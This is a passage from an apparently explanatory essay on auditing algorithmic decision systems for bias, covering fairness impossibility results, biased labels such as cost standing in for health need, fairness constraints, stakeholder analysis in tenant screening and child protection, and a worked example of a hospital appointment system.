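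The hospital cannot tell what is wrong from the selection gap alone. If a second hospital had only 20 people in group B with a high need for care, and all of them had high costs, the same model would again select 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. Every figure in the cost column would be the same, but the model would miss nobody with a high need. An auditor with only cost records could not tell the two hospitals apart, however many patients they had. Equal selection rates can be just as misleading. If 80 people in group B had a high need and half of them had high costs, the model would select 40 people from each group but miss half of the people in group B with a high need.

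Different tests also matter to different people. A sick patient cares about the false negative rate, the chance that the model will overlook her. A nurse with a list of patients the model selected cares more about how many of them are ill. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) prove that if people's preferences do not depend on their group, a system under which nobody would rather be judged as a member of the other group must have equal error rates for both groups.

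### Why a score usually cannot pass every test

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was partly about which test to use. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this equality made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable.

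Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in both groups. Its false positive rate would then be 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. If base rates differ between groups and the PPV is equal but below 100 per cent, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the tool rates nobody as high-risk.

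Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. In each group, a share s of the people with score s have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

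A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, m₁ the average score of its members with the outcome, and m₀ the average score of its members without it. The first condition makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀. The other two conditions make m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups, so p must also be the same, unless m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

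The hospital's model falls under both exceptions. When the hospital tests against cost, the base rates are 40 and 20 per cent, but the model predicts perfectly and so meets all three conditions. When it tests against need, the base rates are equal, so a score could meet all three, but this one does not. The hospital therefore cannot blame this failure on the impossibility results, because it comes from predicting cost instead of need.

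When neither exception applies, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS could keep the same PPV for both groups and lower the Black false positive rate to the white one, but only by missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thinks accepting unequal PPVs may be better in some cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that when people respond to how they are classified, adjusting the stakes of classification can remove the conflict. That might work for some penalties or rewards, but it would not help the hospital, since people cannot simply choose to be less ill.

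Passing more bias tests does not guarantee that a system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever the data for two groups differ, a system can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one. But the failed test may compare something that nobody cares about, so the theorem does not show that every system is unfair in a way that matters.

### Testing against a faulty label

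Tests of error rates and calibration usually treat the label as correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that fairness papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure that bias. Chouldechova raises this problem in her own analysis. Her data include only reoffenders who got caught, and according to the FBI figures she cites, police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes.

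Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much errors in reoffending records could matter for COMPAS. They assumed, for simplicity, that the records were right for Black defendants but missed some white reoffenders. If the missed reoffenders made up 12 per cent of white defendants, the two groups would have the same true reoffending rate. Even then, most of the gaps in error rates became larger in most of the scenarios they considered, because missed reoffenders with low scores are additional mistakes by the tool that were recorded as correct predictions. The measured false negative rate for white defendants was 48 per cent, but under this assumption their formula allows a true rate anywhere between about 37 and 60 per cent.

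Nobody knows how many reoffenders were missed, so this does not establish how biased COMPAS is, but it weakens the argument that the tool's unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of offending. Testers can also use Fogliato and colleagues' method in other bias tests to calculate how large an error in the labels would overturn a finding.

Research on medical images provides more direct evidence, because experts can draw accurate outlines to compare with faulty ones. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) uses the term "biased ruler" for a flawed label that misstates the differences between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* reports an experiment on photographs of faces in which researchers increased the distortion in one group's labels from 50 to 75 per cent. The gap in accuracy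 measured against the distorted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, which would suggest the model was becoming fairer, but the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent.

A faulty label can also cause a false alarm. *False Confidence* (2026) tested a model that outlines neck bones, using 76 images with both expert and automated labels. The automated labels were so similar to the model's outlines that they removed much of the normal variation in its scores. As a result, age differences too small to matter clinically became statistically significant. Since biased labels can hide a gap or make a trivial one look important, testers cannot assume the true gap is larger than the measured one.

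### When enforcing equality makes things worse

Many organisations use the same measures to correct a system. During training or when turning scores into decisions, they add a fairness constraint, a rule that some quantity must be equal across groups.

Suppose the hospital in the example has 60 places and decides to select 30 people from each group. It has to turn away 10 people in group A who are in high need and find 10 more people in group B, but its cost model cannot identify which of the remaining 80 are in high need. If it picks at random, on average only 2.5 of the 10 will be. Group B does slightly better, but the programme reaches an average of 52.5 people in high need instead of 60. With a good measure of need, the hospital could select 30 people in high need from each group.

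Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found a similar problem in the synthetic version of the 2019 health data. When they trained a cost model without race, white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. Adding race largely removed this difference, so the new model appeared fairer when tested against cost. But the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score widened, because the new model predicted each group's spending more accurately and so reproduced the difference in spending more closely.

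Constraints on error rates can backfire too. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example with two groups in which 200 members of group A and 300 members of group B qualify for something. Group A's records are correct, but a quarter of group B's are wrong. The constraint requires the model to find the same share of the people whom the records list as qualified in each group. For a single rule applied to everyone, the results are:

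| Rule | Qualified people found in A | Qualified people found in B | Shares found according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule on the records | 200 of 200 | 200 of 300 | 100% and 50% |
| Most accurate rule that meets the constraint | 100 of 200 | 200 of 300 | 50% and 50% |

The constraint makes the rule appear equal, but it halves the number of qualified people found in group A without helping group B. In experiments on real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that enforcing this kind of constraint without accounting for label errors could produce models that could not tell the two outcomes apart. Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues likewise conclude in *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* that requiring equal error rates can increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured.

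Sometimes, though, the same constraint corrects for biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers records that wrongly list some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. If these mistakes are random, the people still listed as qualified are a representative sample of the group's qualified members. A model that finds 70 per cent of them will also find about 70 per cent of the rest. A constraint based on the faulty records is therefore still correct, and it stops the model from rejecting the whole group.

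The benefit can be large. Suppose the groups are the same size, equal shares of each are qualified, and the best possible rule misjudges 10 per cent of each group. Training without the constraint rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group once the records miss more than about 44 per cent of its qualified members. With the constraint, training still finds the best rule until the records miss about 89 per cent. The second figure follows from a condition in Blum and Stangl's work that *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) later proved exact.

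This more hopeful result has some practical support. *ABCFair* (2024) tested several fairness methods on a school dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label. The models learned from the biased label, and making them fairer seemed to reduce their accuracy when measured against that label but increased it when measured against the unbiased one. This was only one dataset, but the result suggests that some of the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy against biased labels.

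Whether a constraint helps therefore depends on how the errors got into the records. In the hospital example, the errors are far from random, because the records miss people who cannot get to a doctor, and the model's inputs include those people's low past bills. The model identifies everyone in group B whom the records list as high-cost but no one else in the group with high need, so a constraint based on cost would have nothing to correct. Before using a constraint, a team needs evidence from outside the labels about why they are wrong.

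### What tests do well and what they need

Statistical tests remain one of the best ways to find bias, despite these problems. Different people can repeat a test on the same data to check one another's work. When the health algorithm's manufacturer repeated the 2019 analysis on its own national data, it found the same bias. Tests can also cover far more people than interviews, which helps reveal small differences that affect thousands of people.

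Statistical bias tests can also find disparities that nobody has reported. A Black patient whom the health algorithm passed over had no way of knowing that healthier white patients had the same score. Women who never saw the advert for science careers could not complain about missing it. Even a person who suspects unfair treatment usually knows only her own case, and finding a pattern requires comparing many cases.

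Good tests need, above all, a better measure of the outcome than the label under suspicion, which organisations often lack. Mhasawade and colleagues' method for spotting a biased label requires at least one other measure whose relationship to the true outcome is the same for every group. They leave open whether a biased label can be identified without one. In their health experiment, they treated the number of chronic conditions as unbiased. Even though this measure is imperfect, it can reveal a problem, as it did in the original study.

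A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot directly calculate error rates for everyone who applied. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines predicting the missing outcomes and including these predictions in the bias test. Mistakes in the predictions then distort the measured gap between groups. If the lender underestimates how many rejected applicants from one group would have repaid, it will also underestimate how many good applicants from that group it turned away.

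Testers also need to know which groups people belong to. Some organisations do not collect data on race or disability, and estimate it from other information. Mhasawade and colleagues cite research showing that such estimates can make a system look fairer or less fair than it is. Even with accurate group data, some groups may be too small for a reliable comparison. Separate comparisons by gender and by race can also miss a problem that mainly affects Black women.

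The findings of a bias test also depend on the tester's access to the system. ProPublica found unequal error rates by comparing COMPAS scores with later arrest records. Explaining a gap usually requires inside access, which Obermeyer and colleagues had. An outsider who can only submit invented applications can test whether changing the name changes the score, but not whether the system predicts the right outcome.

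### How well audits work in practice

Much of the recent evidence comes from applying tests to stored datasets, where researchers can change the data or compare several measures. This evidence is more useful for identifying how audits can fail than for estimating how often they do.

Narla applied a common correction that sets a separate cut-off for each group in eight evaluations covering areas such as lending, healthcare and education. The correction reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where it had been below 5 points. An organisation that applies the correction everywhere as a precaution could therefore create disparities where there were almost none.

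The failures also depended on how Narla measured them. All five large gaps that had not improved did improve when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on data that the model had not trained on. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same correction had worked. In healthcare, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use are biased.

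Checking predictions may not be enough to judge the decisions based on them. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studied systems that predict people's outcomes and then divide a fixed budget among those people. Requiring the groups' average predicted outcomes to be close still left about a third of the original disparity in true outcomes. Collecting more data would not have removed what remained, so even a large audit of predictions alone would have given false reassurance.

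Bias tests can also miss problems that develop after the tests are run. According to Narla, organisations typically audit a system once, at launch, although its fairness can change when they retrain it or when different people start using it. Two widely used free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, produce a report for a single point in time, while a commercial Amazon tool can repeat its tests on new data and send alerts. Narla's monitoring method adds up small breaches over time to detect gradual changes. He tested it only on simulated changes, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real system.

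Regular monitoring is sensible, but it cannot make up for a bad label. The 2019 health algorithm, for example, could have passed monthly calibration tests against cost for years.

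## Social and ethical analysis of the setting where a system is used

The 2019 health algorithm overlooked some sick patients, probably because they could not get time off work to see a doctor. The hospital's data did not record this. Contextual analysis is a set of methods for finding such facts and deciding what follows from them. The analyst works out whom a system affects, interviews and observes some of those people, compares what each group values, and asks whether the decision should be based on a prediction at all.

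### A tenant-screening example

Suppose a company sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will fall behind on the rent. The label used to train it is whether a past tenant's landlord filed for eviction within two years. Against this label, the score's error rates are almost the same for every race and for both sexes, so it passes a bias test.

The analyst begins by listing everyone the score affects. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, use an engineering standard's definition of a stakeholder, which covers anyone with "a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". Here that includes landlords and applicants, as well as applicants' children, the building's current tenants, and people who have stopped applying after several refusals. Any table of error rates omits this last group because the company has no scores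 for them.

The harm from a wrong score also depends on how many landlords use it. If few do, a family with a wrongly low score can look elsewhere. If most landlords in town do, the same mistake counts against the family with most of them, even though the error rate is no higher. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies a similar risk with a vendor that screens job applicants for many employers. It also finds adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of 1,746 positions examined separately, a pattern that combined figures can hide.

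Interviews and observation come next. Tenants might explain that one large landlord files for eviction whenever rent is a week late, while another phones first. If ten tenants of each landlord pay a week late, the records will show ten filings by the first landlord and none by the second. Applicants who resemble the first landlord's tenants will then receive lower scores, even though both groups paid equally reliably. Watching letting agents at work might show that busy agents reject everyone who scores below 60, although the company may advise them to ask for more information when a score is below 40. Error rates calculated at 40 would then not reflect the agents' actual decisions.

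The analyst can organise what people say in a matrix, with stakeholders in the rows and values in the columns:

| | Secure housing | Money | Privacy and a fair hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A low score can mean months in temporary housing | They pay a fee for each application | They cannot see or correct the records behind the score |
| Current tenants | They fear eviction if they complain | Unpaid rent next door may delay repairs | A rent dispute could lower their own score later |
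| Landlords | They want tenants who stay | They want rent on time | They want reasons they can defend in court |
| Screening company | It has little at stake | It earns money from each report | It wants to keep its formula secret |

The matrix makes conflicts easier to see, such as the one between the company's secrecy and applicants' need to correct mistakes. It can also reveal effects outside the application process. For example, current tenants might put up with broken heating because they fear that withholding rent would leave them with an eviction record.

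The last step is to ask whether anyone needs the prediction. *Which Humans?* (2025) recommends starting from the problem instead of assuming that AI is the solution. If the landlord's problem is missed rent, insurance or a payment plan might solve it without ranking applicants. The landlord could also accept the first applicant who meets a published income requirement. But the analyst should also find out what landlords would do without the score, because even a flawed score might be an improvement if they would otherwise turn away everyone with a foreign surname.

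### Five abstraction errors

Computer scientists often describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, a habit called abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that abstraction fails when the goal is fairness, because fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts and employers, rather than to the tools inside them. They describe five ways it fails, which they call "traps".

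The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A developer may guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparities in detention below some limit, but the guarantee fails if judges don't always follow the score. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a study of Kentucky, where introducing a risk score benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within each county, release increased similarly for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Testing the score alone could not have predicted this difference between counties.

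The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it does not suit. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The tool's risk thresholds therefore lead courts there to detain too many people.

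The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. For example, under the four-fifths rule in American law, a group's selection rate falling below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate is only the start of an argument. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job, and the applicant can then try to show that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available. Software that checks only the 80 per cent figure omits both of these steps.

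The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people and values around it. Judges have many reasons for punishing someone, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only how dangerous the person might be. Selbst and colleagues worry that judges will give dangerousness more weight because it comes with a number. Evidence on whether scores influence judges varies from place to place. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study in Virginia in which higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. It also summarises a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment that found little overall effect on judges' decisions.

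The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. Courts use risk scores partly to predict who will miss a hearing, but Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances.

These traps are useful prompts, but they don't settle how much of the setting an analyst should include. A model that includes judges could also include the police, prosecutors and voters. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model everything and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, add that social remedies can fail if they are designed without regard to the technology. For example, a ban on collecting data about race can prevent an organisation from using fairness methods that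 need those data.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The tenant score fits this definition, but PredPol does not because it makes predictions about places.

From 387 articles, reports and web pages, the researchers collected 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences and enough documentation to study. These were COMPAS, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for child maltreatment, HireVue for job performance, EAB Navigate for school dropout, Upstart for credit, Facebook's suicide prediction, Optum's ImpactPro for medical risk and Velogica for life insurance. They looked for seven flaws in each:

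| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not produce good decisions | Setting higher bail for people with high risk scores can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The label differs from the goal | The Allegheny tool predicts placement in foster care, not maltreatment itself |
| The training data differ from the people scored | Upstart knows about repayment only for people who received loans |
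| People's futures are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs does almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance | COMPAS cannot be calibrated and have equal false positive rates when groups reoffend at different rates |
| People cannot contest decisions | A glitch distorted some Allegheny scores, and families had no way of knowing |
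| People adapt to the system | COMPAS asks defendants whether "a hungry person has a right to steal" |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They also argue that fixing the flaws would make these systems much less attractive. A proper appeals process needs staff, which reduces the savings from automation, and measuring the effects of decisions can take years of experiments.

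The public accepts such systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The researchers argue that if the systems do not deliver these, their use is "presumptively illegitimate". Some uses may still be acceptable, but developers must justify a system before using it, and critics should not have to prove harm each time. The researchers provide 27 questions for developers to answer, and ask for a stronger justification when the consequences are severe or people have little choice. For example, a tenant score used by every landlord in town would need a much stronger justification than a system that selects people for holiday adverts.

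They also suggest alternatives, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or simple public categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers. People could understand and argue about these categories, which could reflect gratitude to health workers as well as the risk of death.

Shifting the burden of proof is reasonable for decisions about housing or liberty. The claim that the flaws are inherent is weaker. The flaws vary in degree, and a table of which ones are present does not measure how much harm they do. For Velogica, all seven entries are based on partial or circumstantial evidence. Some flaws are also easier to reduce than the argument implies. Changing the label of the 2019 health algorithm, for example, removed most of the measured racial gap.

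### Comparison with human decisions

The main reply to this critique is that people have many of the same flaws. A landlord who trusts his instincts also predicts badly, relies on poor proxies and rarely explains a refusal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that simple rules can be crude or favour well-organised interest groups. They accept that a system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse.

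The best test comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment in an American county. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The tool resembled the one in Allegheny, which also predicted foster care placement rather than maltreatment itself.

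When workers had access to the tool for a case, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Workers also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these reductions were not statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black. The tool's developers led the research programme that included the trial, although the researchers registered the trial in advance and measured harm with independent hospital records.

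This is strong evidence that a tool with an imperfect label can still help people. However, the workers did not simply follow the score. They seem to have used it to look more closely at families' current circumstances, and the researchers estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Human discretion also mattered in Allegheny, according to an analysis cited by Pandey and Saxena (2026) in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in investigation rates, which workers reduced to 9 per cent.

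The trial therefore supports using a score to inform trained staff more than it supports basing decisions on the score alone. It also doesn't solve the problem of contestability, since families the agency does not investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

### Whether comparing groups is enough

Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, thinks research on algorithmic fairness has focused too much on differences between groups. He argues that even if journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be using it to help decide whether to jail people before trial for crimes they might never commit. A defendant could object that the state owes her better treatment, even if it treated everyone else equally badly.

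Journalists found that Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants on video, gave the same video a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that scores people almost at random might pass every test that compares groups and still make applicants perform for a machine to no purpose. Employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres, so the burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. A bias test of one employer's tool would not reveal this.

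Narayanan calls fixing bias in hiring tools "a bandage for a bandage". In his view, companies buy these tools because they don't know how to choose good employees, and a bias audit repairs the tool without improving the hiring process.

Group comparisons have nevertheless led to changes. Narayanan credits public pressure over discrimination with getting Facebook to change its advertising system, Amazon to abandon its résumé tool, and British police to change a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. Comparing groups also exposed the problem with the health-cost label. So he is right that passing a bias test does not make a system just, but "category error" is too strong a description of tests that can uncover an injustice.

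He also does not want to replace numbers with discussion. He praises a survey that asked people to choose between spending different lengths of time in jail and being the victim of different crimes. Their answers suggested that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. The researchers concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This finding, which came from measuring the harm of detention, challenges pretrial detention for every group.

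### Whether the analysis changes systems

Governments have turned parts of contextual analysis into official procedures, with mixed results. Canada requires its agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire made up mostly of fixed questions, many answered with yes or no or a point on a scale. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards a system needs. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment missed much of what applicants described, such as the strain of waiting without knowing why. Applicants also turned to one another to guess how officials made decisions.

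Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and the study did not test whether the assessment changed the system. But the study shows that an agency can complete the required form and still overlook an important effect on people.

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but consulting the affected groups is optional. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the final text says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of these groups.

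Inviting people to take part does not guarantee them influence. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, officials reported holding six meetings about the child-protection tool. The outside participants named in the records included service providers, advocacy groups and a judge, but no affected families. Such families had objected in other research to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the official records did not mention this objection.

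Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input. The city council renewed it despite years of organised opposition. A 2021 law required public hearings for new surveillance technology but made an exception for emergencies, which the police could define themselves.

Oakland gave its residents more power. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents they requested.

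Pandey and Saxena relied on written records, so they could have missed informal influence. They also chose the three cases to illustrate different outcomes. Still, the contrast between the cases suggests that consultation matters more when officials cannot proceed without it.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after a team has settled on the objective and the data, and recommends involving them when a city commissions or buys a system. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) likewise reports that experts usually keep control of defining the problem.

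Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, seems to find the opposite. Of 131 participatory AI projects, 85 involved people in formulating the problem, 72 in governance, and only nine in model development. But the collection includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it probably overrepresents the better ones. It also does not measure whether that influence improved anyone's life.

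Stakeholder involvement looks less promising in ordinary commercial practice. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and compared their answers with 56 guidance documents. The guidance recommended involving stakeholders partly to give affected people more power, whereas companies mostly did it for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with rules.

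*The Right to AI* (2025) describes a project in which participation led to an algorithm that gave higher priority to organisations serving poorer communities when allocating donations. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. It failed partly because people objected to its low accuracy and feared that it would reward patients for neglecting their kidneys. These cases show that outside views can change an objective or stop a system, but none of the studies here compares similar systems built with and without consultation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

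### Who is consulted and what happens when they disagree

The findings of contextual analysis depend heavily on whom the analyst talks to. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers tend to hear from groups they already know or that already have a public voice, while the people subject to a system often have little say. In the tenant example, a tenants' union is easy to find, but its members already have homes. Rejected applicants are harder to find because they are scattered and many don't know that a score was involved. The EU law doesn't resolve this difficulty, because people whom an algorithm has grouped together may not know that they share a situation.

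Even a well-chosen group of stakeholders will disagree. Current tenants may want strict screening, while applicants want a second chance. A matrix can record this conflict, but somebody still has to decide. An operator can choose the comments that suit it and say it consulted everyone. This would be harder if the operator published the objections it rejected and its reasons.

Asking more concrete questions may also help. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people cannot usefully rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they discover their priorities by choosing between actual policies. An analyst could therefore show tenants, applicants and landlords two versions of the screening rule, one that counts every eviction filing and one that counts only cases the landlord won. She could also show them who would get a flat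 under each version and how much rent landlords would probably lose.

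## Combining statistical tests with social and ethical analysis

Contextual analysis identifies which outcome matters and which groups to compare, and bias tests then measure how large the gap is and whom it disadvantages. In tenant screening, for example, an analyst needs statistics to show tenants how each version of a screening rule would change who gets a flat. She also needs to conduct interviews first, because without them a version that counts only the eviction cases the landlord won might not have occurred to anyone.

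*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that needed both statistical tests and social and ethical analysis. Its emergency department, like most in America, decided whom to see first using the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance, so the hospital worried that it was a poor measure of urgency. The researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then used diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records to identify patients with those conditions. By this measure, the index caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

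The setting also determined which errors to count. A first assessment takes few resources, and staff can move on if the patient turns out not to be urgent, so overlooking a critical patient is much worse than seeing a healthy one early. The care programme in the 2019 health study had few places, and giving one to somebody who didn't need it took it from somebody who did, so the researchers in that study cared most about calibration.

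### The label-choice audit

The *Playbook* sets out a four-step procedure: list the organisation's algorithms, screen each one for bias, retrain or drop the biased ones, and make someone permanently responsible for the work. It counts any number that informs a decision as an algorithm, including simple scoring rules. Staff may not realise they use one, so the *Playbook* recommends open-ended interviews and a search of databases for words such as "score" and "risk". A senior executive, called the "steward", leads the work with advice from a committee that should include affected people.

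Screening starts by defining the ideal target, which is the information that would best serve the decision, and the actual target, which is the variable the algorithm predicts (its label). Even the actual target can be hard to establish. In the *Playbook*'s example, the team using a tool believes it predicts "risk" and learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs.

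The auditors then choose groups to compare, partly by asking people which groups they think are badly served. They check whether the score is calibrated against the actual target, which can expose problems such as unrepresentative training data. Then they repeat the check with a measure of the ideal target, as the 2019 study did with chronic conditions. Since every measure of something like health is imperfect, Obermeyer and colleagues advise repeating this second check with several measures.

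If the groups differ, the first remedy is to retrain on a label closer to the ideal target. When no such label exists, the organisation may have to collect one. One of the researchers' partners wanted to help people with poorly controlled diabetes, but a model trained on all its patients would have treated those without a blood sugar test as healthy. It instead trained the model only on tested patients, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk. The kits matter because a model that works for tested patients may not work for the others. If no remedy is good enough, the organisation should suspend the algorithm or stop using it.

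Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* recommends the same test to regulators. An auditor needs only the scores and data on the ideal target, so a company can keep the workings of its algorithm secret. The article is too optimistic when it describes the solution as "simply a matter of matching" the actual target more closely to the ideal one, because people may disagree about what is ideal.

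Obermeyer and colleagues report that a badly chosen label is by far the most common cause of bias they have found in their work with dozens of organisations. They give no count, and organisations that seek help with bias may not be typical.

### An appointment system that double-books patients

The *Playbook* lists missed-appointment prediction as a likely source of bias. It identifies the ideal target as voluntary absences and the actual target as all absences, and warns that some groups face more barriers to attending than others. A hypothetical hospital example shows how the whole procedure might work.

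A hospital clinic loses many slots to patients who do not turn up. It buys a system that predicts who will miss an appointment, and double-books the 140 slots in every 1,000 that the system predicts are most likely to be missed. If the first patient stays away, the second fills the slot, but if both come, one has to wait.

The steward talks to receptionists and patients, and learns that the appointment letters and the cancellation line are only in English. She therefore decides to compare patients who need an interpreter with everyone else. For six months, staff phone people who missed appointments and ask why. The hospital has to decide whether forgetting counts as voluntary, and decides that it does. These are the results for the final month:

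| | Patients who need an interpreter | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 200 | 800 |
| Double-booked | 60 | 80 |
| Double-booked and missed for any reason | 24 (40%) | 32 (40%) |
| Double-booked and missed voluntarily | 6 (10%) | 20 (25%) |
| Double-booked, but the patient came | 36 | 48 |

The system passes the test against its actual target, since 40 per cent of the double-booked patients in each group stayed away. It fails against the ideal target, because the share who stayed away voluntarily was 10 per cent in one group and 25 per cent in the other. The burden is also unequal, as patients who need an interpreter arrived to find their slot shared in 18 per cent of all their appointments, compared with 6 per cent for other patients.

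The phone calls help explain the gap. Of the 18 double-booked interpreter patients who missed their appointments for other reasons, eight had tried to cancel but could not make themselves understood on the phone. The hospital had recorded these eight as no-shows, which is label bias. Most of the other ten could not get time off work or had no transport.

The hospital retrains the system to predict voluntary absences, using the first five months of answers, and tests it on the sixth. The new version double-books 20 interpreter appointments and 120 others. In each group, 30 per cent of these patients stay away voluntarily, so it passes the *Playbook*'s test. It fills 50 empty slots instead of 56.

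That loss points to a difficulty with the *Playbook*'s choice of ideal target. A hospital that only wants to fill slots should predict every absence, whatever the reason. The argument for predicting only voluntary absences is that people should not get worse service because they have no car or cannot use an English phone line. This is a judgement about fairness, which the hospital cannot settle by making its predictions more accurate.

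The hospital could also change the decision. If it sent text messages in patients' own languages with a link for cancelling, some of those eight slots would become free in advance, and the clinic could offer them to other people without double-booking anyone. It could also use predictions of involuntary absence to find patients who have no transport and offer them a lift.

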